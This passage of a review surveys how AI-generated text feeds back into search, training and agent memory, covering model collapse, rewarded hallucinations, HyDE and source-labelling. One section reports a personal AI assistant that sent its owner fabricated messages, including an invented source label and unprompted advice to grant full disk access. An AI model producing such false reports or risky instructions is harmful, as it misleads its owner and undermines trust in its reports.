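Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, tested how AI-written articles affect search results and the accuracy of answers to factual questions. They took 1,000 questions with known answers and found ten web pages for each through Google. GPT-5-nano then wrote 20 articles per question, each blending several of the original pages into text designed to rank well. The researchers added these articles one at a time. When AI-written articles made up 67% of the available pages,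 they filled about 80% of the top ten results, but answer accuracy had barely changed, going from 68.2% to 67.7% when BM25 ranked the pages and from 68.4% to 70.2% when a language model ranked them.

Accuracy held up partly because the AI-written articles contained the correct answer more often than the original pages did (66.8% compared with 51.7%). This is presumably because each article drew on several pages. No article drew on an earlier AI-written one, so errors could not build up over generations as they might on the web.

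The system did lose independent evidence. If eight of the top ten pages agree on an answer, a user might count eight sources, but all eight are rewrites of the same few originals, so their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond those originals.

Yu, Kim and Kim repeated the experiment with articles in which a model had deliberately replaced facts with plausible errors. With BM25, these articles took up to 24% of the top ten places. The language-model ranker excluded almost all of them, and the model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited them. The researchers report that accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%. That drop could be noise, because accuracy with the other ranker moved between 66.6% and 69.0% even though it let almost no false articles through. The false articles had also started out as clickbait, so the ranker may have rejected them for their style rather than their errors,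 and style wouldn't reveal an honest mistake in a well-written article.

### Model collapse

If a web page misleads a search tool, someone can remove the page. Training is harder to undo because it changes the weights.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when each generation of models trains on the output of the one before. It defines model collapse as a process in which this output pollutes the training data and later models represent reality inaccurately. Rare cases disappear from the output first, and eventually the output looks little like the original data.

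Druck and Smith explain the main cause with a die. Suppose you roll a fair die ten times, never get a 2, and then reweight the die to match the results. The 2 now has a probability of zero and can't come back. Ten rolls of a fair die will miss at least one number about 73% of the time. If you keep rolling the new die and reweighting it, more numbers disappear until only one is left.

In this simple model, the chance that a number is the last one left equals its original share. If a language model answers the Zeus question with Olympia 60% of the time and Athens 40%, repeated resampling would have a 40% chance of ending with Athens as the only answer. The correct answer's only advantage would be its larger initial share. Real models may also introduce errors because they are too simple to represent the data or learn it imperfectly.

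Shumailov and colleagues tested the process on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia text, used it to generate a new dataset of the same size, trained the next generation on that dataset, and repeated the process for nine generations. The ninth-generation model continued a passage about medieval church towers with text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. When the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into each generation's training, performance declined only slightly.

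Later researchers disagree about how far real data prevents collapse. According to *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), models avoid it if each generation's output is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) presents a mathematical result that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because *Strong Model Collapse* compares training on mixed data with training on the same amount of all real data, and a model can do worse by that standard without getting worse indefinitely. The web resembles the accumulating case because many old pages stay online. The review *Context Collapse* (2026) concludes that careful accumulation can avoid the catastrophic outcomes but that synthetic data still causes problems.

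Retrieval can narrow a model's answers much faster than retraining. A training set may hold billions of pages, while a search tool passes the model perhaps ten, so one article can make up a tenth of what the model is given. A single article made the answers to about a fifth of the comparison questions collapse in one round, while most of the original sources were still there. Random drift doesn't fully explain this speed, because it would normally take longer, which suggests that the answers were following the new article.

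### False statements that training rewards

A model can also learn from its own text within a single training run. As with search agents, a reward for the final answer can reinforce false statements the model wrote before reaching it.

*LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly answers "Mount Everest" after considering that the mountain is in Arizona and 3,000 metres tall. Because the answer is rewarded, training also reinforces the false statement about Arizona. ZeroSearch and SSRL exclude simulated search results from the training signal, but training normally includes the model's reasoning.

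Atmakuru and Goyal tested the effect on six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families. The models trained on TriviaQA and on QuALITY, a set of questions about articles and short books that the models had first studied in a separate round of training. For each suitable training question, the researchers took an output with the correct answer and had GPT-4.1 mini find a false statement in its reasoning. They turned that statement into a multiple-choice question with three other options, then put the question to copies of the model saved at different points in training. The memorisation score of a false statement h is

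m(h) = [1 / (T − p)] · Σ a(Mⱼ, h) − a(Mₚ, h), summed over j = p + 1 to T

Mₚ is the model just before the training step that rewarded h, and the Mⱼ are its later versions up to the end of training at T. The value of a is 1 if the model picks the false statement and 0 otherwise. If Mₚ doesn't pick the false statement but three of four later versions do, the score is 0.75.

On average, models picked falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often after being rewarded for them. For falsehoods they produced on questions outside the training set, the increase was 0.17 points. The increase for rewarded falsehoods ranged from 3.2 to 6.9 points across all six models and both datasets. After a second pass through the training questions, the models generally still picked the rewarded falsehoods about as often. A common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point reduced this increase by only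 about half a point.

Retracting a false statement made almost no difference to its score. On TriviaQA, statements the model later retracted in its reasoning averaged about 3.8, and those it did not retract averaged 3.9. The researchers presumably drew a separate sample for this comparison, because if they had simply split the statements in the main result, the overall score would lie between the two groups' scores, and for all six models it lies outside. Still, the two scores are consistently close across models, which makes sense because the reward applies to the entire output and does not distinguish a claim from its correction.

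Memorisation was generally strongest on the hardest questions, and GRPO's scoring formula may explain why. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question and a correct answer scores 1. If only one attempt is correct, its advantage is (1 − 0.125) / 0.33, or about 2.6. If seven are correct, each has an advantage of about 0.4. Training therefore reinforces a lucky answer to a hard question, and any false statements that led up to it, about seven times as strongly as a correct answer to an easy one.

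The models also rejected the options less often after training with the reward. When the researchers replaced one option with "None of the above", the share of questions on which models chose it fell by an average of 7.23 percentage points. For the largest Qwen model, the share on QuALITY fell from 41.6% to 24.0%. Falsehoods on questions outside the training set showed no consistent change.

### What the multiple-choice test can show

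The test measures change well because it targets one particular falsehood, software can score it exactly, and comparing each model with its earlier version removes much of the effect of how tempting the options are. But choosing a statement from a list is easier than producing it, so a rise of 4.83 points doesn't mean that models would state five more of every hundred falsehoods in ordinary answers. To test something closer to ordinary answers, Atmakuru and Goyal measured the probability that models assign to writing each false statement after its question. This probability rose sharply right after the reward and stayed higher, with no comparable rise for the unrewarded statements.

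The test also does not show that models come to prefer the falsehood to the truth. The researchers treat "None of the above" as the correct choice, which implies that none of the listed statements is true. A model might pick "Arizona" from four wrong locations and still answer "Nepal" when asked where Everest is.

The comparison is also limited because the unrewarded falsehoods come from questions that the models never trained on, so the two groups differ in more than the reward. Tracking falsehoods from wrong answers to the same training questions would separate the effect of rewarding a statement from the effect of practising its subject. Overall accuracy improved in these experiments, by 3.2% on TriviaQA and 8.9% on QuALITY over two passes, so a developer who looks only at final answers could easily miss the damage.

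### An agent's own memory

A model's output can also return as input without leaving the system that stores it. An AI agent that runs for months keeps notes, summaries and old messages, and includes some of them in the context of later requests.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied one such system, a personal assistant with about 40 scheduled jobs and roughly 1,100 stored notes. Over eight weeks, Wu recorded 22 failures that the automated checks missed. In four of them, the system turned the failure or some misplaced text into a plausible but false message.

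In one case, a nightly job looked for themes across about 290 notes. A malformed character broke a request, and the server returned an error. The program printed the error to the same output channel as the results, so it saved lines such as "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if they were findings. The model that received them had instructions to look for connections, and it wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models. The assistant sent this analysis to its owner as a routine digest. Adding one instruction that sent error messages to a separate channel stopped errors from being saved as findings.

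In another case, a monitoring program sent an alert, and the system saved it in the chat history as an ordinary message from the assistant. Thirty-six minutes later, the owner asked an unrelated question about software architecture. The model replied that it had received a follow-up task and told the owner to give a background program full disk access. Weeks later, Wu found that disk permissions were causing a problem elsewhere in the system, but the model had no basis for the advice when it gave it.

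A third message falsely announced the community release of a new version of the owner's project. The model had received a list of the day's relevant research papers, inferred from it that the new version must have been released, and invented a source label for the news. In the remaining case, a simple fallback script, rather than a language model, presented leftover headings as a weekly review.

The text the system had stored was often accurate. The server error, the alert and the research papers were all real, and the false claims appeared when a model processed them without identifying what kind of text they were. Checking the stored text for accuracy would not have prevented that. The system's 4,286 automated tests didn't catch these failures either, and people found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something odd.

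This is a study of one system by the person who owns it. Claude helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper, and nobody independent checked how Wu classified the incidents. The results therefore can't show how common such failures are. The paper's explanation of their causes is easier to trust, because the reports are public and trace each error through the system step by step.

Memory also lets such an error repeat. If the digest about the platform crisis had gone into the notes, the next nightly job could have read it as more research on the subject. The digest would no longer have contained any error codes to make a reader suspicious.

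## How can generated text be used without being counted as evidence?

A system can discard a generated passage after one use so that it doesn't come back as a source. *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels* (Gao, Ma and colleagues, 2022) introduces a search method that works this way, called HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings). A model writes a hypothetical answer, the system uses it to find real documents, and the reader gets only those documents.

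### A draft that only steers the search

Retrievers such as DPR compare questions and documents as lists of numbers. But a question seldom reads like the page that answers it, so developers usually train such a tool on many labelled pairs of questions and relevant documents. HyDE needs no labelled pairs because it compares documents with documents:

1. InstructGPT receives the question with the instruction "Please write a passage to answer the question".
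2. Contriever turns this draft into a list of numbers.
3. The system finds the real documents with the most similar lists.
4. It returns those documents and discards the draft.

The model can also write several drafts. For N drafts d₁ to d_N, a question q and an encoder f, the system searches with the average

v = [f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)] / (N + 1)

Suppose a draft names Athens instead of Olympia as Zeus's city. Most of its other words would still belong on a page about Greek gods and their cities, so the search may well return the right pages. The reader sees "Athens" only if a real page mentions it.

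Gao and colleagues expect the encoder to filter out false details because it compresses a whole passage into one short list of numbers. They didn't test this, for example by changing one name in a draft and searching again. A city's name could easily change the list a lot, and a draft that wrongly named Athens would then shift the search towards pages about Athens. Averaging several drafts should help if their errors differ, but not if every draft names Athens.

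The table shows results on two sets of web searches, from 2019 and 2020. The score, nDCG@10, is higher when more of the relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

| Search method | 2019 set | 2020 set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 50.6 | 48.0 |
| Contriever, question alone | 44.5 | 42.1 |
| Contriever with HyDE | 61.3 | 57.9 |
| Fine-tuned Contriever, question alone | 62.1 | 63.2 |
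| Fine-tuned Contriever with HyDE | 67.4 | 63.5 |

The draft raised the basic retriever's scores by about 16 points on both sets. It helped the version trained on labelled searches much less, and drafts from Flan-T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, lowered that version's scores by one or two points. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend HyDE mainly for new search systems. As a system collects data, a trained retriever can handle the common searches, with HyDE used for rare and emerging ones.

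Later evidence casts some doubt on the last part of that advice. In *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested HyDE on fact-checking with seven language models. For each claim, they checked whether any sentence in the draft followed from the evidence that human annotators had marked. The next table gives the share of that evidence that appeared in the top five results when GPT-4o mini wrote the drafts. SciFact is a set of scientific claims.

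| Search | FEVER | SciFact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim alone, all claims | 26.8 | 55.1 |
| HyDE, all claims | 37.3 | 61.2 |
| HyDE, draft contained a sentence from the evidence | 40.0 | 68.4 |
| HyDE, draft contained no such sentence | 23.4 | 50.8 |

HyDE seems to help when the model already knows the evidence and to hurt slightly when it doesn't. However, the first row covers all claims, and the claims in the last row may be harder for any search. To settle this, Yoon and colleagues would need to report the plain search's results on those claims alone. One of their SciFact results also fits the explanation poorly. Only 27.6% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's drafts contained a sentence from the evidence, compared with 59.1% of GPT-4o mini's, but the two models improved the search by almost the same amount.

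Still, drafts may well work worst on obscure and recent subjects, where people most need a search. A developer could reduce this problem by also searching with the plain question and keeping both sets of results. *Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval with Embeddings from Relevance Feedback* (2024) instead proposes having a language model judge the relevance of documents to guide the search.

The documents HyDE finds depend on the draft, even when they are good. A draft that names Olympia will make pages about Olympia rank higher, and a page that a model wrote in answer to the same question may resemble the draft most closely. Agreement between the draft and these pages is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with pages found by searching with the question alone.

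### A draft alongside retrieved text

Many systems keep the draft and give it to the reader model together with real documents. This raised GenRead's average score. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) examined the approach more closely in *Evaluating Self-Generated Documents for Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Large Language Models*. Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters) wrote up to ten passages for each question and then answered it, using 500 questions from each of four datasets. ELI5, the only new one, contains Reddit forum questions that call for long, simple explanations.

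| Text given to the model | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER | ELI5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.0 | 32.9 | 77.2 | 26.8 |
| Wikipedia | 52.6 | 36.3 | 66.8 | 26.7 |
| Ten generated passages | 56.6 | 37.2 | 88.8 | 24.4 |
| Both | 57.6 | 39.1 | 87.0 | 24.7 |

Compared with using no text, adding generated passages raised scores by 4.6 points on TriviaQA, 4.3 on HotpotQA and 11.6 on FEVER, but lowered the ELI5 score by 2.4. With only one generated passage, the TriviaQA score was 49.6, lower than with none.

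The drop on ELI5 may reflect style more than accuracy, because answers there are scored by how many words they share with a reference answer. Li and colleagues also had the model write passages in eight styles, which combined a formal or conversational tone, detailed or broad content, and headings or no headings. Formal, detailed passages with headings scored 20.9 on ELI5, while broad, conversational ones without headings scored 26.4. On average over the four datasets, passages without headings scored 51.6 and those with headings scored 49.9. Tone and level of detail changed the average by 0.1 points.

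The large gain on FEVER calls for more caution. Annotators wrote FEVER's claims from Wikipedia, yet Wikipedia passages strangely lowered Qwen's score by ten points. The prompt may be partly responsible. Whenever it included passages, it also included an instruction to say if they didn't contain the answer, and such a reply would count as wrong on a true-or-false question. A generated passage nearly always addresses the claim, so this instruction would mostly affect answers based on retrieved passages.

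Other models didn't show the same advantage. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) scored 83.0 on FEVER with Wikipedia and 70.8 to 74.8 with generated passages in the eight styles. Using these passages alongside Wikipedia lowered its score to between 65.4 and 75.2, although plain encyclopedia-style passages raised it slightly, to 84.2. Developers should therefore test generated passages on their own model and task before adding them to a working retrieval system.

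FEVER includes the true claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released the 1997 film *Soul Food*. Qwen wrote passages in different styles that rejected the claim but credited the film to different companies, including Cleopatra Pictures, Warner Bros., HBO Films and New Line Cinema. Comparing these details would show that the model was guessing, so a system that samples several passages should compare their supporting details as well as their final answers.

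Li and colleagues also had a language model rewrite the Wikipedia passages in the style of the generated ones before combining the two. This raised Qwen's average over all eight styles from about 51.0 to 52.6 but slightly lowered Llama's. Rewriting also turns the only outside text into generated text and may introduce new errors. A system that rewrites passages should keep the originals and show them to anyone who wants to check the answer.

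### Finding a training document behind the answer

A developer with access to a model's training data can search it for a document that supports an answer. Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, did this with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, whose training data is public. Their system, RETAIN, retrieves the ten training passages most similar to a question. A fine-tuned copy of Pythia classifies each passage as sufficient or insufficient to answer the question, and a second copy answers from the first sufficient passage. If no passage is sufficient, the system replies "I don't know".

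The researchers tested this on 11,266 TriviaQA questions. R-Tuning, the best of the other methods, trains a model to label its answers as sure or unsure.

| Method | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, told that it may decline | 3,340 | 7,700 | 220 |
| R-Tuning | 4,400 | 6,860 | 10 |
| RETAIN | 5,850 | 3,470 | 1,950 |

RETAIN gave more right answers and about half as many wrong ones. The researchers had found a supporting training document for all but 594 of the questions, but RETAIN refused 1,950. It therefore declined at least 1,350 questions that the training data could answer.

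Checking the passage was essential. On a score that balances precision and recall, Pythia alone reached 30.8 and the full system reached 58.6. Without the check, the copy trained to answer from passages scored only 19.7, because its training passages had all been relevant.

Kusuma and colleagues also report that training documents helped more than outside ones. When they supplied a document known to support the answer, the score was 68.3 if it came from Pythia's training data and 60.6 if from TriviaQA's own collection. They suggest that a text works better as context if the model has already seen it. But the difference could come from how the documents were selected. A language model had judged each of the training documents sufficient to reach the correct answer, and the TriviaQA documents apparently didn't go through the same filter.

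A training document is much better than a generated passage because a person can open and read it, but it is still not independent evidence. If the document is wrong, the model may have learned the error from it, in which case the two agree because they share the error. A model's developer can use training documents to explain an answer or to decide when the model should decline, but a doubtful claim still needs an independent source.

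The method also takes a lot of compute. Building the main index for a training set of 207 billion tokens took 240 hours on three high-end GPUs, and many newer models train on trillions of tokens. For most leading models, only the developer could apply the method.

### A model with few facts to recall

Developers could train a model to remember less instead of tracing the source of what it remembers. In *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026), software replaces names in the training text with placeholders before training. A sentence about Taylor Swift, for example, becomes a sentence about PERSON467. Dates and numbers stay in place. When someone uses the model, the software replaces names in the question and documents in the same way, then restores the real names in the answer.

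The researchers trained pairs of small models, with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, on the same text with and without names. On the fill-in-the-gap test that Petroni's group built, the largest ordinary model answered 40.3% of questions from memory and its knowledgeless twin 3.8%. With documents to read, the knowledgeless models did better. These are the results for a pair with 1.7 billion parameters and five Wikipedia passages per question:

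| Dataset | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA | 52.8 | 63.4 |
| FEVER | 79.6 | 84.2 |

The relative gain is 20–26% on the first two sets and about 6% on FEVER. The knowledgeless model also declined to answer more often, for example on 19% of Natural Questions items instead of 11%.

Cohen and colleagues think the gain comes from the model having learned to rely on the supplied text. The placeholders might also make the task easier. Most answers to trivia questions are names, and the possible answers stand out in a passage full of tags like PERSON467. In a control, the researchers replaced names with random names of the same kind, which should also have kept the model from learning true facts. That model scored 38.1 on Natural Questions, much closer to the ordinary model's 35.7 than to the knowledgeless model's 44.9. The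 random names may have made the training text confusing, so this doesn't prove that the placeholders caused the gain. A better test would give the knowledgeless model the Natural Questions passages with real names, but the researchers made that comparison only on other tasks. On one of them, FEVER, its score dropped from 93.8 to 89.6 with real names.

A model without facts of its own also has little basis for rejecting a false document. When researchers added irrelevant or misleading sentences to the context, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 78.5%, and the knowledgeless model's fell from 92.0% to 82.6%. The knowledgeless model's smaller drop is encouraging, but the test mixes distractions with falsehoods, so it can't show what would happen if a retriever returned a fluent generated page with the wrong answer.

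The main drawback is having to train a new model from scratch. Continuing to train an ordinary model on anonymised text achieved about three-quarters of the gain on factual questions with documents, but the model could still answer 28.5% of questions from memory, down from 34.1%. A knowledgeless model is also nearly useless for factual questions when the search fails. The experiments used at most 20 billion tokens, so they don't establish whether the approach would work at the scale of a leading model.

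### Labelling the origin of each phrase

A system that mixes recalled and retrieved text needs to record which is which. Wu's assistant passed along an error message and an old alert without labeling their origin, and the model that read them invented stories around both. The simplest method is for software to attach a note to each piece of text, such as "written by a model, no source" or "from this page, fetched today", and keep it attached whenever the text is passed on.

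In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built source labels into the model. They marked the factual phrases in the training text and excluded them from what the model learns to predict. When writing, the model produces a special marker wherever a fact should go. The software then uses the network's internal state at that point to search a store of phrases, each linked to its source document, and inserts the best match. A pair of markers around the inserted text distinguishes it from text the model generated from its weights.

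The researchers' best model, with 360 million parameters, scored 21.7 on SimpleQA Verified with the store and 0.5 without it. An ordinary model with the same design and training data scored 1.3. They point out that 21.7 is higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on the public leaderboard. That comparison is uneven, because the benchmark is meant to test memory and only the small model could look facts up.

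A label shows where a phrase came from, not whether it is true or relevant. On a set of questions about mostly obscure subjects, more than half of this model's errors came from retrieving the wrong phrase. The source may also be a page that another model wrote. Feldman and colleagues' design makes such errors easier to investigate, since a person can open the document and delete a bad entry from the store. The store for their largest experiment held about 2.2 billion phrases, and building it required annotating the whole training set with software.

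### A worked procedure for one question

A developer can combine several of these ideas without training a new model. For the question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?", the procedure could go like this:

1. Draft an answer from memory, such as GenRead's passage about Olympia.
2. Split the draft into claims and mark each one as recalled. "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia", "Olympia was a city" and "Olympia held games for Zeus" need separate support.
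3. Search with the original question as well as the draft, and with a rival answer such as Athens. Have the model read the results without the draft in its context. One of them, the Wikipedia article on ancient Greek religion, supports only the games and a sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia.
4. Trace where the results come from. Suppose three travel sites call Zeus the patron god of Olympia in nearly the same words, and none cites a source. They count as one source at most, and as none if the original could be a model's output.
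5. State what the sources support and decline the rest. The answer might be that Zeus had a sanctuary at Olympia, but that the search found no reliable source for calling him the patron god of a city there.

There is good evidence that drafting helps a model recall a likely answer, at least on short factual questions. The evidence is even stronger for using drafts to fetch documents, which improved *ListQA* scores far more than reasoning did. Hiding the draft while the model reads the retrieved documents is a sensible precaution, because GPT-4 usually followed its own passage even when only the retrieved one was right. However, the tests with conflicting passages didn't try hiding the draft.

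Marking claims as recalled is reasonable, and a note about a text can change how a model uses it. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted far fewer false answers when the prompt warned of errors and told it to use its own knowledge. Because the prompt combined a warning with an instruction, the tests don't isolate the effect of a label. A second model could review the claims at this stage, but its approval shouldn't count as a source.

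Tracing documents to their origins matters mainly because copies add no further evidence. In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, one outside document raised the odds that an answer was right to 56 to 1. Three independent documents of the same quality would raise them to about 11,000 to 1, while three copies of one document would leave them at 56 to 1. Someone who mistakes copies for independent reports will be far too confident. Copies can be hard to spot because rewritten pages are seldom labeled as such, but shared wording, shared odd mistakes and a common citation are useful signs of copying.

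RETAIN provides direct support for declining when no document is sufficient, though it also shows that a system will turn away many questions it could have answered. That loss belongs in the cost of the procedure, along with the searches and the time. Leaving it aside for simplicity, the check is worth running when

share of answers it corrects or withholds because they are wrong × cost of a wrong answer > cost of the check

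Suppose a model is wrong on 20% of questions and the procedure catches three-quarters of those errors, or 15% of all answers. Five searches at 0.9 cents each cost 4.5 cents, so they are worth running if a wrong answer costs more than 30 cents. If a person also spends ten minutes tracing sources, at $30 an hour, a wrong answer has to cost more than about $34. For a model that is wrong on only 2% of questions, the thresholds rise to $3 for the searches alone and about $336 with the person's time included.

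Few people would go through the full procedure to settle a pub quiz question, and a draft from memory is fine for brainstorming or choosing search terms. Searching only when the model seems uncertain, as Fan and colleagues tried, would require fewer searches but miss confident errors. A court filing, such as the one in which Schwartz relied on Varghese, easily justifies the full procedure.
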